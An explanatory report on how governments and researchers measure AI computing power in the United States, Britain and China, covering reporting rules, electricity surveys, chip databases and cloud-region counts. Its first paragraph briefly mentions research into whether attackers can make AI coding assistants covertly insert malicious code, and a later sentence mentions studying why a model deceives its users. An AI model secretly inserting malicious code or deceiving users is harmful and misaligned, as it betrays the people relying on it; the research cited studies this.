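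Supporters of public compute reply that academics should not be trying to build a rival to GPT-6. Much of the work the pilot supports needs little computing by company standards and has no obvious commercial buyer. The results of two projects, for example, would not have been much more useful with more chips. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while appearing to work normally. A group at Cornell University built a simulator in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that they did worse on more complex knots.

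The reply is less convincing for research on the strongest models themselves. A university team that wants to know why a leading model deceives its users can't learn this with any confidence from a much smaller one. If the model is open, the team can study it directly, and the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University lets researchers examine the internal calculations of very large open models on the pilot's machines. If the model is closed, the team needs access from the developer. The pilot offers credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, but these normally let researchers only send questions and read answers, not inspect the model's internal calculations.

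How the Energy Department's computers compare with those of companies depends on the task. A company cluster in Memphis does not run nuclear weapons simulations, and chipmakers increasingly sacrifice the 64-bit precision that such work needs when they design AI chips. But to train large scientific models, the department needs the same chips as the companies. This is a practical reason for it to partner with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle, even though the government gets only part of each machine's time under these partnerships.

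## How the US government counts privately owned computing power

Companies own most of the computing power in the United States, and no federal agency has a full list of it. President Biden ordered the owners of the largest clusters to report them, but the order lasted less than fifteen months. The government has since relied mainly on electricity use as a substitute measure. A national laboratory estimates how much electricity data centres use, and the federal energy statistics agency plans to survey them directly from 2027.

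### The duty to report large clusters

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. DatacenterDynamics quotes the definition of such a cluster as machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

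The order also covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would need about 12 days to do that much computation at peak speed, or 29 days at 40% of that speed. The duty therefore applied to machines that could train a reportable model in about a month.

DatacenterDynamics noted that the order did not specify the precision. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold depends on it, and on whether the owner counts the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for sparse models:

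- 16-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s, or 143 MW of IT load
- 8-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 51,000 H100s, or 72 MW
- 8-bit with sparsity: 10²⁰ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 25,000 H100s, or 36 MW

A company with 60,000 H100s in one building could have argued that it was above or below the threshold. Isambard-AI would have reached only about 5% of it at 16-bit precision.

The threshold applied to each cluster separately, so a company with 200,000 H100s split evenly across ten sites would have had nothing to report. Clusters of newer chips need fewer of them to reach the threshold, about 40,000 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 16-bit precision.

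### The proposed quarterly rule and the end of the order

Commerce began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. It sent this to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to, so it may have missed firms that only rented out chips. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed regular reports. The text in the Federal Register (2024) sets out the procedure:

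1. By the 15th of the month after each quarter, a company emails BIS if it has passed either threshold or plans to within six months.
2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. The company has 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing further to report confirms this for seven quarters and can then stop.

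BIS also closed some gaps in the definition. It excluded sparsity from the calculation of computing speed and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second but still did not specify the numerical precision. The rule covered American companies' foreign branches, so it could have applied to some clusters in Britain.

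The rule was better designed for learning about models than for counting chips. BIS listed four subjects that its questions had to cover: training plans, control of the finished model, safety tests and other risks. The list did not include a cluster's location or computing power, although the executive order required that information and BIS could add questions.

BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is strangely wide given that BIS had already carried out a compulsory survey, though it may have been protecting confidential answers. The reports would have covered only companies above the thresholds, but BIS could have had detailed answers about two months after a quarter ended, along with companies' plans for the next six months.

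President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the instruction to collect the reports before BIS had finalized the rule. The 2024 survey answers are now of little use for measuring capacity because companies have installed so many chips since then.

### Estimating electricity use from server shipments

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory in California, estimates how much electricity American data centres use. Its December 2024 report put their 2023 use at 176 terawatt-hours (176 billion kilowatt-hours), or 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

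The laboratory has no meters in these buildings. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the latest edition, work from equipment sales instead:

1. They buy data on shipments of servers and AI chips from the market research firms IDC and Omdia.
2. They estimate how many chips go into each type of server and how long the servers last, which is five years for those with AI chips. This gives the number in use, 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips.
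3. They estimate each type's average power draw from its maximum power, its idle power and how hard it works.
4. They multiply this by the number of servers and the hours in a year, and add storage and network equipment.
5. They multiply the result by the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, which averaged 1.45 in 2024.

The third step is the least certain. A server that draws 8 kW when working averages 3.2 kW if it draws 2 kW when idle and works 20% of the time. If it draws 3 kW when idle and works 30% of the time, it averages 4.5 kW, about 40% more with the same chips.

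There is little evidence for choosing between such assumptions. The 2024 edition assumed that AI servers doing inference ran at 40% of their capacity. Smith and colleagues assume 20% by 2030, because industry experts told them that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused the rest of the time. They had no measurements to confirm this. They assume that idle servers draw 20% of their maximum power, which is a measured figure, although some experts suggested that it could be 50% in commercial data centres.

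| Year | December 2024 edition | June 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh | About 168 TWh |
| 2024 | Forecast only | 192 TWh, 4.7% of US electricity |
| 2028 | 6.7–12% of US electricity, up to 580 TWh | 464 TWh |
| 2030 | No forecast | 649 TWh (range 521–843), 11.8% of US electricity |

The 580 TWh figure is from RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab*, and the revised 2023 figure follows from the 14% growth that Smith and colleagues report for 2024. Their 2024 estimate averages 22 GW, compared with roughly 0.8 GW in Britain.

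These electricity figures are useful for planning power stations, but nobody can reliably convert them into computing power. In one 2030 scenario, busier servers and higher idle power raise electricity use from 649 to 782 TWh with no additional chips. Newer chips also do more work with the same electricity, and the total includes ordinary servers, storage and cooling.

The shipment data come closer to a count of chips. They show just over seven million AI chips shipped in 2024, a figure partly inferred from sales revenue and average prices. IDC also assigns the whole world's supply of custom AI chips, such as Google's, to the United States, because nobody has data on how many go elsewhere. Recent editions of its forecasts cut the number of chips expected in 2030 by as much as half, while expected revenue rose, because buyers are moving to fewer, more powerful chips.

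The laboratory's totals do not show who owns the equipment, and they arrive late. The historical data in the June 2026 edition end in 2024, an 18-month delay. Outside estimates offer only a partial check. One Harvard-led study, reported in Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026), estimated that 403 data centres use about 82 TWh of electricity a year.

### Asking the data centres

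The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, is trying to replace these assumptions with answers from operators. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot surveys, using online forms in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one data centre. The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, cooling, the site and its servers.

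Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked that month for a mandatory annual survey. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied that the agency planned to develop one, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). In his letter, Abbey called the pilots "a necessary step" and promised a second round in at least three more states, with a revised questionnaire.

On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed the national version, Form EIA-872. It would go to every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT load, enough for about 700 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. The first survey, in 2027, would cover 2026, so equipment that started up in January 2026 would go unreported for at least a year.

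EIA would publish only totals, so the public would not learn what any one company uses. It has not yet published the survey questions. If EIA asks for the number and type of AI chips, it could produce the first official count covering both large and medium-sized sites. If it asks only about electricity, the survey will improve the Berkeley estimates, but converting them to computing power will remain as uncertain as before. EIA also does not specify in the notice whether operators must reply. Comments are due by 26 January 2027.

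### Utilities, export licences and company accounts

A new law adds a source of data that does not depend on data centres' cooperation. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The act mainly concerns permits for energy projects, but Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that it also requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centres separately. EIA must revise Form 861, its annual survey of utilities, to include computing sites.

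Utilities already meter these customers to bill them, so the sales figures should be accurate. They won't include electricity that a data centre generates on its own site, which matters more as developers install gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. A utility also doesn't know what chips its customer uses, or whether the servers are training a model or storing photographs.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, recently approved a proposal for a register of large loads. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that utilities must enter customers who use 50 MW or more, including in PJM, a grid covering much of the eastern United States. The thresholds of the different schemes are far apart:

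| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Approximate H100s | Who reports | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10²⁰ operations a second | 25,000–101,000 | Owner of the cluster | Revoked |
| Register of large loads | 50 MW | 25,000, if the 50 MW includes cooling | Utility | Approved |
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of IT load | 700 | Data centre | Proposed |

Export licensing gives the Commerce Department some information about chips that leave the country. An application names the buyer and destination before the shipment, but a licence does not prove that the exporter sent the chips. Sales within the United States need no export licence, so licensing records can help to count the chips that went abroad but not those that American companies have at home.

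Listed companies publish accounts within weeks of each quarter's end, much sooner than any energy survey, but they report sales in dollars rather than numbers of chips. A supplier's $3 billion in AI chip sales could mean 100,000 chips at $30,000 each or 75,000 at $40,000. Smith and colleagues add that makers of custom chips usually report combined revenue without showing what each customer bought, and that the companies using those chips rarely disclose how many they have installed. Accounts also seldom separate a company's chips in the United States from those it has abroad.

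Trump's June 2026 order on sharing new models and the Genesis Mission's list of computers are both voluntary for companies, so neither fills this gap.

### The case for compulsory reporting, and the objections

Supporters of compulsory reporting want it for different reasons. Warren and Hawley want to stop large companies from passing their electricity costs on to households. In their letter, they cite an estimate that data centres will cause about half of the growth in American electricity demand between 2025 and 2030. A state regulator deciding who pays for a new power line needs to know how much of the predicted growth will happen.

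*Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that Congress should require data centres to report electricity use separately for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and for training and inference. It notes that estimates of the electricity used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. Better data would also let researchers test the assumption about inference that Smith and colleagues could not verify.

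In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a military reason for counting privately owned computing power. It wanted to know which companies had the hardware to build advanced models, so that the government could judge whether the defence industry would have access to those models and whether they were safe to use. Counting chips is much more useful for this purpose than measuring electricity use.

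Security is the most serious objection. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A single file listing every large cluster's location and capacity, along with the companies' plans for the next six months, would be valuable to a foreign spy. The locations alone are less secret, because outside researchers already publish many of them. The Defense Production Act, the law BIS relied on, forbids disclosure of such reports unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This rule protects the companies, but it would also have kept the figures from state regulators, researchers and, by default, the British government.

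The reporting burden looks small for companies of this size. BIS expected its rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 had to report. EIA expects its survey to take 12,200 hours, or under nine hours per response, at a total cost of about $1.2 million. Reporting training and inference separately, as ARI proposes, would take more work because the same chips can do both and may switch several times a day. Companies could also object that the split would reveal how much of their capacity they devote to new models.

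The legal objection to the BIS rule was stronger than the one to the energy surveys. The Defense Production Act lets the government gather information to assess whether industry can support national defence. Counting large clusters fits that purpose fairly well. Permanent quarterly questions about the safety tests of commercial chatbots are harder to justify, although BIS argued that weapons makers would come to depend on the same models. The reporting duty also came from an executive order, so the next president could end it by revoking the order.

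EIA's survey still needs approval from the White House budget office, and the government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it until that office gives it a valid control number. The new reporting duty on utilities is more secure because Congress would have to repeal it. Congress could protect a chip count in the same way by requiring EIA to ask for the number of chips on Form EIA-872.

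## Independent estimates of how much computing power each country has

Official counts in both countries have large gaps, so comparisons of national computing power have to rely on independent estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Britain's share is less certain but is probably between 2% and 4%. American companies designed nearly all the chips that make up Britain's share and probably own most of them.

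### Listing the clusters

The often-quoted comparison of countries' computing power in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is based on a list of AI chip clusters. Researchers from Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI compiled the list from company announcements, the Top500 list and records of which machines had trained well-known models. They multiplied the number of chips in each cluster by the peak speed of that type of chip, without sparsity, and added up the results by country. In early 2025 the United States had 75% of the listed total and China 15%. The paper describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal.

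The list included only clusters that had at least 1% of the leading AI supercomputer's performance when they opened. In March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100s, so Isambard-AI would have qualified easily. Colossus 2, the largest known site today, would raise the threshold to nearly 15,000 H100s, almost three times Isambard-AI's size. As the leading supercomputer grows, the rule gradually excludes new machines of the kind that governments buy.

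The list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The researchers believe the country shares are still broadly right, but this depends on Chinese clusters being about as easy to find as American ones. If the list included 16% of American capacity, 8% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 65% for the United States and 26% for China, and overall coverage would still be between 10% and 20%.

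Epoch AI says it still maintains the database, now called "GPU clusters", and last updated it on 13 March 2026. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which maps 482 clusters from the database with known locations, gives the United States 77.6% and China 10.8%. China's lower share could mean American companies have built faster, or Chinese owners publish less. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

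The cluster data give little more than an upper limit for Britain. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the European Union below 5% and all remaining countries, including Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states, at 5% combined. MUFG also writes that the United States "controls" 75% of frontier AI compute, but the researchers recorded where the machines are and warned that this does not necessarily show who uses them.

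### Satellite images, permits and cooling fans

Epoch AI's newer database covers data centres, many of whose owners say little about what is inside. The analysts work out the contents from the outside, in four steps:

1. They find a site through news reports, company statements or satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised the company's usual building design.
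2. They buy detailed images and search for permits. Backup generators, for example, normally need an air quality permit that states their number and capacity.
3. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert this into IT load.
4. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, and divide the IT load by the power each chip needs with its share of the servers and network.

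At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed almost exactly the same capacity. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated an impossible 1.5 GW for a single building.

Most estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI. A building with an estimated 100 MW of IT load would hold about 57,000 chips if each chip needs 1.74 kW, including overheads. If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true number could be anywhere from 41,000 to 80,000. The estimate may also assume the wrong type of chip.

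By late November 2026, the database covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT load, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI calculates the share using an uncertain estimate of the world total. In September, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

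Adding up these sites by country would overstate the American share, because the analysts started with the United States and most of the sites are there. They also miss many data centres below 100 MW, which may affect the total for Britain more than the total for the United States. The database is much better for comparing individual sites. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 7% of Colossus 2's and 19 times Isambard-AI's.

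### Working back from sales and customs records

Chip sales give a better world total, because five companies design most AI chips and their accounts cover chips in buildings that no analyst has found. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing products in the financial year to January 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of such revenue comes from hardware. A hardware share of 97% and an illustrative average price of $30,000 per chip would mean 3.3 million chips. Epoch AI does this calculation separately for each chip type, using reported prices and Nvidia's statements about shipments.

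Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. For most of the detailed estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least, because Amazon uses its own chips and publishes little about them. Epoch counts chips from delivery, which can be weeks or months before they are switched on.

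Sales records don't show where chips end up, so Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate the American share at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The American figure is close to the 75% from the cluster list. Because the two methods have little data in common, this agreement is the best evidence that the figure is about right.

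China's share is less certain because of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In a report for Epoch AI, Isabel Juniewicz estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Her median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million, or at most 13% of the world's stock. The smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American export controls generally allow.

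### The Oxford and OECD surveys of cloud regions

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute count the places where cloud companies offer AI chips to the public, because a data centre's size doesn't help users who can't rent its chips. A start-up in Manchester that needs 64 chips for a month, for example, has to rent them from a cloud company and cannot use Colossus 2.

For *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a 2025 study with Aalto University in Finland, the Oxford team chose nine cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market. They listed each provider's cloud regions, which are groups of large, connected data centres, and checked which regions offered AI chips and what kind. They also recorded the nationality of each provider and chip designer.

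ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that, of 225 cloud regions identified, 132 had AI chips available. Those 132 regions were spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Most countries had no cloud regions with AI chips.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has turned this approach into an official indicator. Its paper *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) advised governments to plan for capacity, effectiveness (including skills and access) and resilience (including security and sovereignty). The OECD found that no country then had data on its AI computing capacity or a targeted plan for it. Britain has since published forecasts but still has no count of its chips.

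*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025), by the OECD and Oxford researchers, counts cloud regions by location and sorts economies by what is available in them. The United States and China had nearly half of the regions with AI chips, according to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that they have more than 80% of the compute. The cloud-region surveys leave out private clusters and count a region with a few hundred old chips the same as one with 50,000 new ones.

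The OECD has since automated the survey and made it more detailed. Software now asks seven providers' systems which machines they offer in each availability zone, a subdivision of a region with one or more data centres. The OECD then sorts the zones by their best chip:

- Tier 1 can train, adapt and run AI models
- Tier 2 can adapt and run them
- Tier 3 can only run them
- Tier 4 has graphics chips that are unsuitable for AI
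- a further group has no such chips

The first tier is very broad, covering both Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and the far faster B300. Google's TPU v3 appears in both of the top two tiers. The survey does not yet include CoreWeave, Oracle or Huawei. The OECD also publishes the share of a country's zones in each tier, which can mislead because a country with two Tier 1 zones out of three has the same share (67%) as one with 40 out of 60.

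Neither survey can measure any country's share of the world's compute, because cloud companies don't disclose how many chips each zone has. Such surveys can show whether a British company could rent training chips in Britain, but not whether enough of them are available or what they cost.

### Britain's share by location

A rough British figure is possible by combining two sources. McKinsey put the capacity of Britain's AI data centres at 0.5 GW in 2025, and the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. The conversion depends on which chips the British sites use:

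- with H100 servers: 0.5 GW × 704,000 chips per GW ≈ 350,000, or 2.3% of the world total
- with chips as efficient as those at Oracle's Abilene site: 0.5 GW × 1,237,000 ≈ 620,000, or 4.1%

If the world total is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the range for Britain's share widens to about 1.5–6%. The lower half of that range is more likely because few British sites are as new as Abilene, some of the 0.5 GW probably had no chips in it yet, and a British share of 4% would leave hardly any of MUFG's 5% for Japan, India and the other countries included in that figure.

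On the same basis, the United States has about 10.8 million H100-equivalents, between 17 and 31 times as many as Britain. Its population is five times Britain's, so it has roughly three and a half to six times as many per person. China has two to six times as many as Britain in total, but fewer per person.

### Location, owner and chip maker

These shares are very different when chips are counted by owner or designer, the other two levels in the Oxford study of sovereignty. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* derives these figures by dividing each designer's sales among buyers, using company accounts and press reports of large purchases. It assigns rented chips to their owners, so most of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use is counted under cloud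 companies.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, from the 2025 cluster list | 75% | 15% | "Marginal" |
| Location, from customs records | 72% | About 10% | Part of the remaining 18% |
| Location, from McKinsey's 0.5 GW | | | About 2–4% |
| Owner | At least 71%, from five companies | At most about 13%, including smuggled chips | No company large enough for Epoch AI to list |
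| Chip designer | Four of the five largest | Huawei, with less than 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 | None of the five largest |

The British public sector owns Isambard-AI and Dawn, which have about 6,500 chips between them. That is less than 2% of the 350,000 or more chips that Britain's AI data centres could hold. British companies own some of the rest, but the big cloud businesses are American. If chips are counted by the nationality of the company that designed them, Britain has almost none, since all the machines in its AI Research Resource (AIRR) use chips from Nvidia, Intel or AMD.

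Counting chips by owner can also raise the British total. The British company Nscale owns the 30,000 American-designed chips that it is renting to Microsoft at Narvik, in Norway. Counting by where the user has its headquarters could put Britain well above its territorial share, because Google DeepMind alone uses at least 1 million H100-equivalents. But Google owns both DeepMind and the chips, so hardly anyone would call that computing power British in a crisis.

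In *AI supply chain country report*, the Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov (2026) make the same distinction for everything that goes into AI, from helium to chip packaging. They record what a country's companies supply separately from what happens on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, are active in nine parts of the supply chain, but only one of these is in Switzerland. Vietnam has four on its territory and one through its own firms. They warn that neither kind of link alone gives a government control.

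A government that wants "sovereign compute" has to decide which risk it wants to reduce. If it fears losing access to foreign data centres, machines on its own soil help, whoever owns them. If it fears that an American company will obey an order from the US government, the machines' location makes little difference. If it fears losing the supply of new chips, even owning the machines only delays the problem. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that keep data and operations under more local control, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it.

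### A twentyfold rise in a fast-growing market

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect buyers moving between two generations of Nvidia chips.

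Britain plans to expand AIRR twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, which means growing 1.8-fold a year, or doubling every 14 months. Quarterly sales growing 2.5-fold a year would be about 98 times as large after five years.

Sales and installed stock grow at different rates, however. If a country has 100 chips and buys 50 a year, its sales don't grow, but its stock rises by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second. AIRR's target concerns stock, so it should be compared with the world's stock, which grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that the world's stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush of 2023.

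The table assumes that nobody retires any chips and that 60% of the chips in use at the end of 2025 arrived that year, as they would if the stock had grown 2.5-fold.

| Growth in yearly chip sales after 2025 | World stock in 2030 compared with 2025 | AIRR's share of it, if AIRR grows twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | Rises fivefold |
| 1.7-fold a year | 20 times | Stays the same |
| 2.5-fold a year | 98 times | Falls by four-fifths |

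AIRR would therefore keep its share of the world's AI compute only if growth in chip sales slowed considerably. Isambard-AI has about 0.04% of the total now. If the current trend continues, a machine twenty times as powerful would have less than 0.01% in 2030.

Britain would do better under the Roadmap's national figure, which has AI data centre capacity growing 12-fold, from 0.5 GW in 2025 to 6 GW in 2030. If chips do 40% more work per watt each year, Britain's computing power would grow about 65-fold, but its share of the world's compute would still fall by a third. With the 3.2 GW in McKinsey's medium supply scenario, its share would fall by about two-thirds.

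Growth may not continue at this pace until 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. The researchers think the chips and the money could be found, but they expect power to be the main limit, since no existing industrial site uses nearly that much. Companies could get round this by training one model across several sites. So far, though, the power demand of the largest single site has kept doubling every ten months since mid-2024.

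Britain's share of computing power can fall while the service its researchers get becomes much better. A British team that needs 10,000 GPU-hours to train a model on eye scans will find it easier to get them if the AI Research Resource (AIRR) is twenty times as large, regardless of how much computing power is built in the US. The share matters to teams that want to study or compete with the largest models, because the computing power those models need is growing too.

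### Choosing a measure

None of the international comparisons is much use for judging research access. A British biologist needs someone to grant her time on a machine, wherever it is, and a commercial data centre in Essex doesn't help her if she can't afford to use it. Governments learn more by comparing the GPU-hours researchers request with the hours they receive, which OpenMined's figures for the NAIRR pilot make possible. The OECD's tiers also help when researchers have cloud credits but rules forbid them to send data abroad.

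Security officials need to know both who owns computing capacity and where it is located. For Britain, the most important figure is how much of the computing used by hospitals, the armed forces and other essential services would keep running if an American company withdrew. National totals don't show this, so the British government would have to review its contracts. Vili Lehdonvirta, who led the Oxford work on cloud regions, sees accepting dependence on American companies and managing it politically as one option. He notes in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* that even GCHQ and MI5 reportedly keep secrets on Amazon's platform. Accepting that dependence looks riskier since the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

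American officials want to know how much compute China can use. Counting chips by location or by owner misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggling makes both estimates less certain. An official would have to add the rented capacity to the estimates of legal and smuggled chips, but only the cloud companies know how much they rent to Chinese customers.

Economic policy is mostly concerned with the use of computing power. The Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain should not try to compete in training the most advanced models but needs the infrastructure to run AI throughout the economy. For that purpose, ministers should track the price and availability of inference for British firms, including inference bought from abroad. The location of data centres matters for grid planning and for local jobs and taxes, and for these questions it is more useful to measure capacity in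 gigawatts than in chips. Ownership of the computing power affects who earns the profits.
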